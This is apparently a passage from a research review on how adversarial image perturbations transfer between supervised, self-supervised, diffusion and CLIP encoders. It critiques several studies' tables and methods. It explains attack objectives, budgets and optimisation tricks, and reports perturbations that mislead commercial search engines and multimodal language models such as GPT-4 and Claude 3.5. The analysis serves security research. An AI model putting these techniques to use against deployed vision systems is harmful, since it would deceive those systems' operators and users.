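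Ilyas et al. argued that standard datasets contain many non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up because they help predict the label. An attack that makes a model classify a ship as a frog adds the non-robust features of frogs to the picture of the ship. Other models trained on similar data have learned the same features, so they make the same mistake.

Their evidence came from specially built training sets. Let g(x) be the activations of a classifier just before its output. The experimenter takes an image x, starts from some unrelated image, and adjusts that image until its activations match those of x:

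minimise ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ over x′.

The new image x′ gets the label of x. If the classifier was adversarially trained, x′ visibly resembles x, and the result is a robust dataset. With an ordinary classifier, a faint change is enough, so a picture labelled "frog" may look exactly like a truck, and the result is a non-robust dataset. In Li and colleagues' version, the total Euclidean change to a non-robust image was at most 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2/255 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

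A new classifier trained on such images still does well on ordinary test photographs. Only the faint patterns in its training images matched the labels, so ordinary photographs must contain those patterns too.

### Training each kind of model on the faint patterns

Li and colleagues object that predicting labels is a weak test of whether a feature is real. An attacker who stamps the same small square on every training picture of a frog makes the square predictive, even though it has nothing to do with frogs. Li and colleagues suggest that a truly useful feature should help under several learning paradigms.

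To measure this, they train an encoder with each paradigm on the robust or the non-robust dataset, fit a linear probe on the same dataset, and test it on ordinary photographs. The relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same paradigm reaches when trained on the original photographs. The cross-paradigm score is the lowest relative usefulness among the four paradigms.

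| Training images | MAE | SimCLR | DDPM | Supervised | Lowest of the four | Lowest as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 |

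In Li and colleagues' table, the cross-paradigm scores for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, don't match the other entries in their rows. By the paper's definition, the scores should be 0.691 and 0.074, unless one of the other entries is wrong. The correction widens the gap between robust and non-robust features, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

The pattern is clear on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, supervised training reaches almost the same accuracy with the non-robust images as with the originals, while the self-supervised encoders reach between a third and a half of their original accuracy. Li and colleagues call the self-supervised results "hardly usable", which is a little strong for CIFAR-10 because they are still well above chance. If an encoder reaches 80% on the original photographs, guessing among ten classes would give 10%, or an eighth of its original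 accuracy.

The experiment also puts any method that learns without labels at a disadvantage. Each non-robust image shows one object clearly and carries a faint pattern belonging to another. In supervised training, the labels reward the network for finding the pattern. A masked-image encoder has to fill in missing patches of the visible object, and a change of two grey levels barely affects its loss. It may ignore the pattern because the visible object is much more prominent.

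Li and colleagues ran a second set of tests that helps check this. They extracted non-robust patterns from the self-supervised encoders and trained all four kinds of model on them. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the images again started as unrelated photographs.

| Patterns taken from | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
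| MAE | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| DDPM | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |

Each paradigm learns best from its own patterns, and most other results are close to chance. Li and colleagues take this to confirm that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one paradigm.

Comparing the two tables weakens that interpretation. The ablation described below includes a model with 78.5% accuracy on clean images, which is probably the SimCLR encoder with a linear probe. If so, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means that it reaches about 34% accuracy from supervised patterns, not far below the 41.8% it reaches from its own. For DDPM, supervised patterns would be at least as useful as its own if its accuracy on the original photographs was 77% or more. The self-supervised encoders seem to be poor at learning from faint patterns of any origin, and two of them may find supervised patterns nearly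 as useful as their own. Self-supervised patterns, however, are of little use for supervised training. The comparison is rough because the patterns came from different optimisation problems and may differ in strength.

Ilyas et al. also define "useful" differently, calling a feature useful if it correlates with the label, regardless of what any model does with it. A pattern that a masked-image encoder fails to learn is still in the data and can still be useful in this sense. Transfer, however, requires both models to respond to the pattern, and the results of Li et al. give a reason to doubt that models from different paradigms respond to the same patterns.

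The second part of the theory was that ordinary training on a robust dataset produces a robust model. Li and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, at 4/255. None of the self-supervised encoders trained on robust datasets kept more than 3% accuracy. The supervised results are less settled. For one robust dataset, accuracy under attack was 0.5% in the conference version and 12.4% in a later revision, where the figure depended heavily on whether training included flipped and cropped copies of the images. Without those copies, it was 4.3%.

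### The transfer matrix

Li and colleagues tested transfer directly with six models on CIFAR-10. Three were supervised models with different architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception). The others were the SimCLR, MAE and DDPM encoders, each with a linear probe on top. Every attack increased the classification loss computed through the surrogate's probe or output layer. They then tested each set of perturbed images on all six models.

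Attacks transferred well among the three supervised models and poorly between paradigms. The results appear only as a heat map, with accuracies shaded on a scale from about 0.1 to 0.8 and no numbers in the cells, so readers can rank the results but can't determine exact transfer rates. The strong transfer among supervised models is plausible given the results in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026). There, AutoAttack perturbations from ordinary supervised surrogates, at a budget of 8/255, raised the average error rate of twelve other ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers from 6% to 97%.

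Li and colleagues infer that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture. They write that the contrastive and supervised models both use a ResNet-50, so only the training signal differs, but their appendix lists a ResNet-18 for the contrastive encoder. The two networks belong to the same family, and a difference in depth alone probably wouldn't stop an attack that transfers from a ResNet to a DenseNet. Still, the comparison isolates the training signal less well than the text suggests.

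The problem is worse for the other two encoders. MAE uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and DDPM uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The three supervised models are all ordinary convolutional networks, so switching from supervised learning to masked images also means switching to a very different kind of network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report in *Defense That Attacks* that projected gradient descent attacks do not transfer effectively between convolutional networks and vision transformers, even when both have learned from labels. The difference in architecture may therefore explain some of the poor transfer to and from MAE, and including a supervised vision transformer in the matrix would have shown how much.

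Training length and clean accuracy also differed. The supervised networks trained for 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, while SimCLR and MAE trained for 2,000. The heat map shows the accuracy that remains after an attack, so a model with lower clean accuracy looks more vulnerable even when it loses the same share of its correct answers as the others. There is also no random-noise control, but this matters less here than in the k-means study because the main finding is that attacks failed.

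### The effect of the attacker's objective

The attack objective is the same throughout the matrix. Li and colleagues also tested other objectives, and the results matter for attacking an encoder without labels.

The usual objective of contrastive training is the InfoNCE loss. For an image with feature vector z, a second altered copy with vector z⁺, and a batch of vectors zⱼ that includes z⁺ and vectors of other images, the loss is

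−log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar vectors from dissimilar ones. During training, a small extra network called the projector processes the vectors before the loss compares them. The linear probe doesn't use the projector and reads the encoder's output directly.

An attack can raise this loss just as it can raise a classification loss. Li and colleagues removed the parts of the full contrastive attack one by one and measured how often the attacked images were still classified correctly.

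| What the attack raises | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.51% |
| Contrastive loss, with projector and random alterations | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss, with projector only | 70.21% |
| Contrastive loss, with random alterations only | 71.09% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 59.76% |
| Distance between clean and attacked feature vectors | 33.20% |
| Classification loss | 0.78% |

The full attack reduces the number of correct answers by about a tenth. Dropping either the projector or the random alterations makes no real difference. All the percentages match whole numbers of images out of 1,024, which suggests a test sample of that size. If so, the three results near 70% differ by at most nine images. Dropping both parts lowers the model's accuracy by about another ten points.

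An attack like Petrov and Kwiatkowska's untargeted one, which only pushes the feature vector away from its starting point, doesn't depend on where the other images in the batch lie and removes 58% of the correct answers. The label-based attack removes 99%, because it pushes the vector across the probe's boundary without wasting any of the perturbation budget on movement parallel to it.

The interpretation depends on which model Li and colleagues attacked, and they don't name it in the ablation. They introduce the ablation to explain why contrastive attacks transfer poorly to supervised learning, which suggests a contrastive surrogate and a supervised target. But an accuracy of 78.5% on CIFAR-10 is plausible for a contrastive encoder with a linear probe and low for a supervised classifier. The twelve ordinary classifiers in the study by Fenaux and colleagues averaged 94%. The code that Li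 and colleagues released also includes a notebook that loads a SimCLR encoder and an accompanying classifier, though nothing ties that notebook to the ablation.

If the model was the contrastive encoder throughout, then surrogate and target were the same network, and the ablation did not test transfer between models. The attacker had full access to the encoder and raised its contrastive loss, yet 70% of the images were still classified correctly. This shows that the gradient of the contrastive loss is a poor guide to the gradient of the classification loss, even within one network. The formula of Demontis and colleagues does not settle how well the two gradients align, so that has to be measured by experiment. An attack this weak on its own surrogate can't show whether two models share a weakness.

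Li and colleagues ran a related experiment on two ResNet-18 networks, one supervised and one contrastive. They attacked each network through the classification loss or the contrastive loss and tracked both losses for 100 steps. Raising one loss had a limited effect on the other. They present this as poor transfer between paradigms, but the same caution applies, because each attack was again measured on the network it targeted.

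So the claim that attacks hardly transfer between paradigms rests mostly on the matrix, where every attack used the classification loss. An attacker with a contrastive encoder and no labels can avoid the worst of the mismatch by displacing the encoder's feature vectors instead of raising its training loss. Li and colleagues similarly write that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute" and that removing the differences improves transfer.

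These results come from small photographs and linear probes. A linear probe can use only the information that a single linear layer can extract from the encoder, and for DDPM its input is an average over one layer chosen from the middle of the network. Large pretrained encoders, or encoders trained jointly with the classifier, may behave differently.

### Interference inside the network

Ilyas et al. and Li et al. agree that adversarial examples involve patterns in the data but disagree about how widely models share those patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network stores what it has learned.

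A network layer with n dimensions can hold only n features in directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it, which is called interference. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, and the network learns to suppress the resulting small errors. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.02 adds only 0.002 per feature but 0.2 in total. Small changes to stored features add up here in the same way as small changes to pixels in logistic regression.

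Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Making the features rarer led the network to store more of them per dimension, and its vulnerability rose, apart from a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension in opposite directions. An earlier study, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), had found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per dimension.

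The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can count their true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers better than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained classifiers have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. Images attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference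 Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability.

The toy network learns to reconstruct its input without using labels, so there is no label for a non-robust feature to predict. Small perturbations still cause large errors. An explanation based on interference applies to every paradigm in the same way.

The implications for transfer are less clear. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests only that superposition "could arguably predict" that adversarial examples transfer. A perturbation made for one network would harm another if both stored similar features in similar arrangements. Two classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to store much the same features, while an encoder trained to fill in missing patches needs different ones. That difference would produce the pattern in the matrix without any paradigm-specific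 shortcuts in the data. But this remains a conjecture, because Gorton and Lewis used toy networks and supervised classifiers.

The two accounts may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same toy setting and finds that adversarially trained networks represent fewer features. They drop the features that are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas et al., which had caused more interference on average than the features they keep. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because the networks have fewer features to store.

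### Whether robust surrogates transfer better

Robust features kept at least 79% of their usefulness under every paradigm on CIFAR-10. If these are the features that models share, an attacker should prefer an adversarially trained surrogate, because its gradient points along them. Two large studies of supervised models have tested whether attacks made with such surrogates transfer better, with conflicting results.

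Awad and colleagues collected 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. From these they chose eight surrogates and sixteen targets, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, averages gradients over darker copies of the image. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their "defended" models come from a public benchmark and use several kinds of defence. The table gives average error rates, which for Awad and colleagues were converted from accuracies. For Fenaux and colleagues, the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

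| Study | Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| | Adversarially trained | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| | Ordinary | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| | Defended | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| | Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% |
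| | Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% |

Both studies find that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets, by 35 percentage points in one study and 2 to 7 in the other. They disagree about ordinary targets, where Awad and colleagues still find robust surrogates better, but Fenaux and colleagues find them worse by 25 points on ImageNet and 51 on CIFAR-10.

The difference in budgets may explain this. An attacker can't reverse a robust feature within a given limit. At 4/255, the perturbation from a robust surrogate acts on features it can barely change and leaves intact the fragile ones that an ordinary target relies on. At 16/255, the attacker can also change robust features, which every target uses. If so, the ranking of the two kinds of surrogate should flip somewhere between the two budgets when the attack and the models stay the same. But the attacks also differed,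 so the budget may not be the whole explanation.

Results from one of the nine attacks, LGV, support the idea that ordinary targets are vulnerable mainly through fragile features. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo the defence. On CIFAR-10, LGV caused error rates of 92% and 95% on ordinary targets when it used the median and the most robust surrogate, respectively. No other attack from these surrogates caused an error rate above 33%. In general, more robust defended surrogates did not reliably transfer better.

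The matrix of Li and colleagues covers only ordinary surrogates at a budget of 4/255, where attacks would work mainly through fragile features. If the budget explanation is right, attacks made on a robust supervised surrogate with a larger budget should transfer better to contrastive, masked-image and diffusion encoders, because they would change features that those encoders also use.

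## Pretrained image encoders as sources and targets of attack

Li and colleagues trained their own encoders on small photographs for their experiment, but most developers download a public encoder and build a classifier, a search engine or a captioning system on top of it. An attacker can download the same encoder, which makes it a perfect surrogate for part of every system that uses it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach very different conclusions about whether it is also a good surrogate for systems built on a different encoder.

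### Attacking an encoder without choosing a task

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked 18 public encoders trained without labels. All are vision transformers, which output one vector for each image patch and another, the class token, that summarises the whole image. They range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters and come from seven training methods. One is MAE, the masked-image method that Li and colleagues also used. I-JEPA predicts the feature vectors of hidden regions instead of their pixels. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network that sees another view of the same image. iBOT and DINOv2 combine DINO with masked patches.

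The attack uses neither labels nor a task. Writing f(x) for the feature vector of an image x, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ),

where μ is the average feature vector over a set of ordinary images. Subtracting μ matters because the vectors of some encoders all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. The cosine between any two of them is then close to 1, whatever the images show.

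The attack takes 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit of 8/255 per colour value. A second limit is tighter. Pulfer and colleagues aim for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 means

10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change) = 40.

The mean squared change is therefore 0.0001, so a typical value changes by 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. At most a tenth of the values can change by the full 8 levels allowed.

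The table shows the results for the smallest DINOv2 encoder. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Its score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match.

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Class token and patch vectors | 2.0% | 13.3 |
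| Classification loss | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Displacing the patch vectors harms each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task, whereas the attack on the segmentation loss leaves two fifths of the classifications correct. In the ablation of Li and colleagues, displacing a feature vector still left a third of the answers correct. The difference may be partly due to image size. These photographs have many more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so more tiny changes can add up.

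Ordinary distortions have little effect on the same encoder. JPEG compression at quality 50 usually changes an image more than this attack does, yet classification accuracy is still 95.8%. The amount of distortion is therefore very unlikely to explain the collapse, although JPEG compression isn't a noise control of exactly equal size.

The attacks also harm other uses of encoders. With the same DINOv2 encoder, the score for retrieving photographs of the same building fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easy version of the test. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder inside PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Although the attack did not involve the language model, PaliGemma's captioning score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. They note that resizing or flipping an attacked image can undo the attack, which limits its use against real systems.

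### From one public encoder to another

Next, Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on each encoder and tested them on the other 17. They measured success as relative efficiency, which is the drop in performance under the attack divided by the drop under an attack on the target's own task loss. The patch-vector attack on DINOv2 lowered segmentation performance by 69.8 points, and the attack on the segmentation loss lowered it by 72.2, so the relative efficiency was 97%.

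Attacks usually did not transfer between encoders, and when they did, the effect was at most moderate. DINO and MSN, which both learn by matching a teacher, were the most susceptible targets. Attacks were more likely to transfer between encoders of different sizes trained with the same method, but even then they often failed, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern. Attacks on a task loss, which use labels, transferred no more reliably.

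This changes how to read the four-paradigm matrix of Li and colleagues, where attacks transferred poorly between learning paradigms. Transfer was also rare among these 18 encoders, even though none learned from labels, all have the same general architecture, and all except the DINOv2 encoders learned from ImageNet. An attack can therefore fail on a new encoder without a gap between supervised and unsupervised learning, at least with changes this small.

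### Fine-tuning the shared encoder

Many developers adapt a downloaded encoder to their own task. In full fine-tuning, they continue training all of its weights. A method called LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing the weights and training a small correction to some of them. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction is the product of a 768 × 8 and an 8 × 768 matrix, so it has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many.

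Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three medium-sized encoders in both ways to classify ImageNet photographs, then attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations computed on the original public versions. The table gives the models' accuracy under attack on ten easily distinguished classes.

| Encoder | What the attack used | Original | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
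| DINOv2 | Classification loss | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Classification loss | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Classification loss | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gives almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removes most of the effect. The remaining damage is uncertain because the comparison does not include the fine-tuned models' accuracy on clean images. Without an attack, the original encoders reached 90.5% (DINOv2), 71.5% (MAE) and 85.8% (MSN), but fine-tuning can raise accuracy considerably, since the fine-tuned MAE reached 87.3% even under attack.

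This experiment also separates two explanations that the matrix of Li and colleagues couldn't. Full fine-tuning turns a self-supervised encoder into a supervised classifier with the same architecture, and the attack stops working, so transfer can fail without a change of architecture. LoRA also trained on ImageNet labels, but the attack still worked, so training with labels isn't enough to stop an attack. The two methods differ in how far the weights could move from the public version. Continuing DINOv2's own label-free training for as long as the full fine-tuning lasted would show whether labels contributed to the attack's failure.

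A fine-tuned model is vulnerable to anyone who knows which public encoder it came from, unless fine-tuning changed the encoder substantially. Keeping the task's classification layer secret gives the developer little protection.

### A generator trained on self-supervised features

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, report far more transfer, from self-supervised encoders to classifiers trained with labels. Like Chhabra and colleagues in their attack on clustering, they train a generator network to produce the perturbations. The generator sees each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images once. It learns, without labels, to make the perturbed image's features in DINO, MAE or both as different as possible from the original's, as measured by cosine similarity.

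In each layer, a transformer encoder computes three vectors for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value flows to the first. The features that Wu and colleagues attack are the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE, both from the next-to-last layer. They also give more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token, which concentrates the attack on the main object.

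The perturbation may change each colour value by up to 10 grey levels out of 255. If the generator uses this full range, a typical value changes about four times as much as in the tests of Pulfer and colleagues. The targets were twelve ImageNet classifiers, tested on 1,000 photographs. The table gives average fooling rates over all perturbed images. CDA and BIA are older methods for training a generator, applied here to a supervised vision transformer.

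| Surrogate | Six convolutional networks | Five transformers | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer, CDA | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% |
| Supervised transformer, BIA | 34.5% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% |
| DINO and MAE together | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |

With both encoders as surrogates, the rate varied from 41% on MaxViT, a transformer, to 97% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Attacks made on self-supervised encoders can therefore transfer to supervised classifiers, including ones with very different architectures, at a budget of 10/255. Distortion alone probably doesn't explain this, because BIA fooled the transformers only 13% of the time under the same limit, although it may have used less of its budget.

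The table does not clearly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that self-supervised features are the better basis for an attack. With one surrogate each, the CDA generator beat the DINO generator on 11 of the 12 targets and the MAE generator on 10. The joint generator beat CDA on 10 targets, but it used two surrogates, and its average on transformers matched CDA's to one decimal place. Switching between CDA and BIA with the same surrogate made a much bigger difference than switching between supervised and self-supervised features.

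Wu and colleagues also ran their method on a supervised transformer, where it did worse on every target than either self-supervised version. This is the closest comparison of the training signals, but the method suits self-supervised encoders. Weighting patches by attention helped with DINO and MAE but hurt with the supervised transformer. They also chose the layer and the kind of vector by comparing success rates on the target models, which a real attacker could not have done.

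The results on robust targets support their conclusion more strongly. The targets were eight classifiers with strong defences, and the budget was raised to 16/255. With one surrogate for each attack, the DINO generator fooled the target 19.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.1% for CDA. It did better than CDA against all eight, though both attacks usually failed.

### CLIP as the surrogate

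CLIP is an encoder trained on photographs from the web and their captions. It has an image network and a text network, which output vectors of the same length. Its training loss has the same form as the InfoNCE loss of a contrastive encoder, except that the caption replaces the second altered copy of the image. One term compares each image with all the captions in the batch, and another compares each caption with all the images.

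CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions that people wrote, many of which name what the picture shows. It sees the word "hen" beside pictures of hens, and it can then classify photographs without further training by comparing their vectors with those of phrases such as "a photo of a hen". *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless describes CLIP as learning without human annotations, on the grounds that captions, unlike class labels, don't come from a fixed list and weren't written to train a classifier. CLIP is thus neither a label-trained nor an unsupervised model. A successful attack from CLIP on an ordinary classifier can't count as transfer from unsupervised to supervised learning, because both models have learned which pictures go with which names.

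Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, made such attacks on 85 classifiers, by their count. They look for a single perturbation T that sends as many images as possible to one chosen class. Let E be CLIP's image network and F its text network. The optimisation aligns the direction in which T moves an image,

E(x + T) − E(x),

with the direction from the image's true class name to the chosen one,

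F("hen") − F("monkey"),

and away from the directions to all other class names. Using differences removes peculiarities of the images, such as a blue tint, that are present both before and after the change. Xu and colleagues also rotate, shift, rescale and partly cover the images at random during the optimisation, so that T doesn't depend on fine details of CLIP. The images come from a different dataset than the one the target learned from.

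At their default budget of 32/255, the average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, where the chosen class was "ship", and 67.1% on ImageNet, where it was "hen". On CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Random noise would not send most images to the same class out of a thousand. But 32/255 is eight times the budget of Li and colleagues, and most volunteers in a small survey could see the perturbations at that size. A targeted perturbation often contains recognisable parts of its target class. If T adds something like a faint hen to every photograph, the classifiers may be responding to a feature that people also use, rather than to a hidden weakness they share with CLIP.

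With CLIP as the surrogate, three established targeted attacks reached average success rates of 9.4%, 11.2% and 28.2% on ImageNet classifiers, while the method of Xu and colleagues reached 69.7%. The same three attacks reached 40.6%, 65.3% and 66.9% with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Testing only the established attacks would therefore have made CLIP look like a poor surrogate for label-trained models.

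Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 photographs, perturbed at 16/255, to commercial services they had not queried beforehand. They report success rates of up to 84% on image search engines and up to 80% on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

Huang and colleagues used CLIP encoders as both surrogates and targets. They built universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255 and tested them on nine CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates. Their success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the perturbation removes, averaged over eight image datasets. It was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, and 75.6% with a pool of 64. At each step, the procedure uses only the few encoders in the pool that the current perturbation fools least, plus some that it has rarely tried.

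Ready-made perturbations that other researchers had designed for ordinary image classifiers removed between 34.6% and 50.8% of the CLIP encoders' accuracy. The highest figure is slightly above the result from a single CLIP surrogate, but the perturbation that produced it was made with several classifiers and a different procedure. So attacks also transfer from classifiers to CLIP. Architecture mattered even among encoders trained on captions. Convolutional surrogates did poorly against transformers, while transformer surrogates also worked against convolutional networks.

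### Changing the input or changing the features

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule that attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on a model's internal features transfer only if the two models arrange their features similarly.

The argument starts with a network that computes a feature vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a weight vector. A second network has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the image affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ directly to each network's features, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

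If Q is a random rotation, the ratio of the two effects is the cosine between two random directions, which typically has a size of about 1/√H for H features. For H = 512, the effect on the second network is about 4% as large as the effect on the first, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

To test the rule, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They optimised a single perturbation to make the surrogate networks classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates. Perturbations added to the activations of a hidden layer worked on the surrogates but rarely on other networks. The exception was the first layer, where some attacks transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' features still resemble one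 another there.

Pulfer and colleagues attack features by changing pixels, and the generator of Wu and colleagues also changes pixels. Both are attacks on the input in the terms of Gupta and colleagues, so the rule does not explain why the perturbations of Pulfer and colleagues usually failed on other encoders.

Their mathematics implies that such an attack transfers. Suppose the attacker changes the pixels to turn the first network's feature vector as far as possible from its original direction. A rotation Q preserves angles, so the second network's vector turns by the same amount. This assumes that both networks compute the same function, which is a reasonable approximation for ten classifiers that differ only in their starting points. DINO and MAE have different objectives, so a change to the pixels that disturbs one may not disturb the other.

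### Budget, optimisation and number of surrogates

The supplement of Pulfer and colleagues contains a better test of what separates the studies. They attacked medium-sized encoders again with iBOT as the surrogate, but relaxed the image-quality target to 32 decibels, which changes a typical colour value by about 6.4 grey levels instead of 2.5. They also compared plain projected gradient descent with two procedures designed for transfer. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. SIA randomly transforms blocks of the image before computing each gradient, which keeps the perturbation from relying on details that affect only the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy after attacks that displace iBOT's features.

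| Procedure | iBOT (surrogate) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 5.1% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| SIA | 0.5% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

All three attacks use the same surrogate, targets, objective and overall amount of distortion. Plain gradient descent removes 6% of DINOv2's correct answers, while SIA removes 57%. Both remove almost all of the surrogate's correct answers, so an attacker can't predict from those results which of the two will transfer. Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between layers. Their attacks transferred best when they used the next-to-last layer, whereas Pulfer and colleagues did the most damage to their own surrogate using the last layer.

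The advantage of using labels also disappears with SIA. With plain gradient descent, raising the classification loss on iBOT harmed all three targets more than displacing its features did, but with SIA, displacing the features harmed them slightly more.

DINOv2 was the most resistant to attack, although its training includes the same objective as iBOT's. It was trained on more images and uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels instead of 16 × 16, and either difference may matter more than the shared objective. A similar training objective is therefore a poor predictor of which encoder an attack will harm.

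Adding more surrogates greatly helped Huang and colleagues but made no apparent difference to Gupta and colleagues, who used up to seven. The likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues' networks all had the same architecture and training data, so an extra one added little new information, whereas Huang and colleagues' pool of CLIP encoders covered several architectures and datasets. DINO and MAE also learned in different ways, which may be why the joint generator did much better than a generator trained on either one alone.

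Together, these factors explain more of the disagreement than the distinction between input and features does. The evidence is strongest for optimisation, because two studies changed it while keeping the models fixed, and success rose severalfold. The effect of the budget is clear for CLIP but harder to isolate for self-supervised encoders, because Pulfer and colleagues changed both the budget and the way they presented the results. Low transfer at 40 decibels, or at the 4/255 budget used by Li and colleagues, may reflect a weak attack more than a lack of shared vulnerabilities.

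### Supervised and self-supervised encoders compared directly

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tests the same attack in both directions between a label-trained and a self-supervised encoder, which none of these other experiments does. The targets are detectors that distinguish real photographs from generated images. Each detector is a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder. The encoders are CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, a transformer trained with class labels, so the comparison doesn't mix transformers with convolutional networks.

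Because the attacker knows the encoder but not the classifier on top of it, Musso and colleagues train a surrogate on real and generated images. The surrogate learns to place each image's features near the CLIP text vector of a sentence describing it as real or fake. The attack then alters an image to move its features from one sentence's vector towards the other's, using 14 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255. When the surrogate and target used the same encoder, the attack succeeded on 100% of images with CLIP, 99% with Swin and 56% with DINOv2. An attack that only displaced the features succeeded about half as often, which suggests that much of the displacement was irrelevant to whether an image was real.

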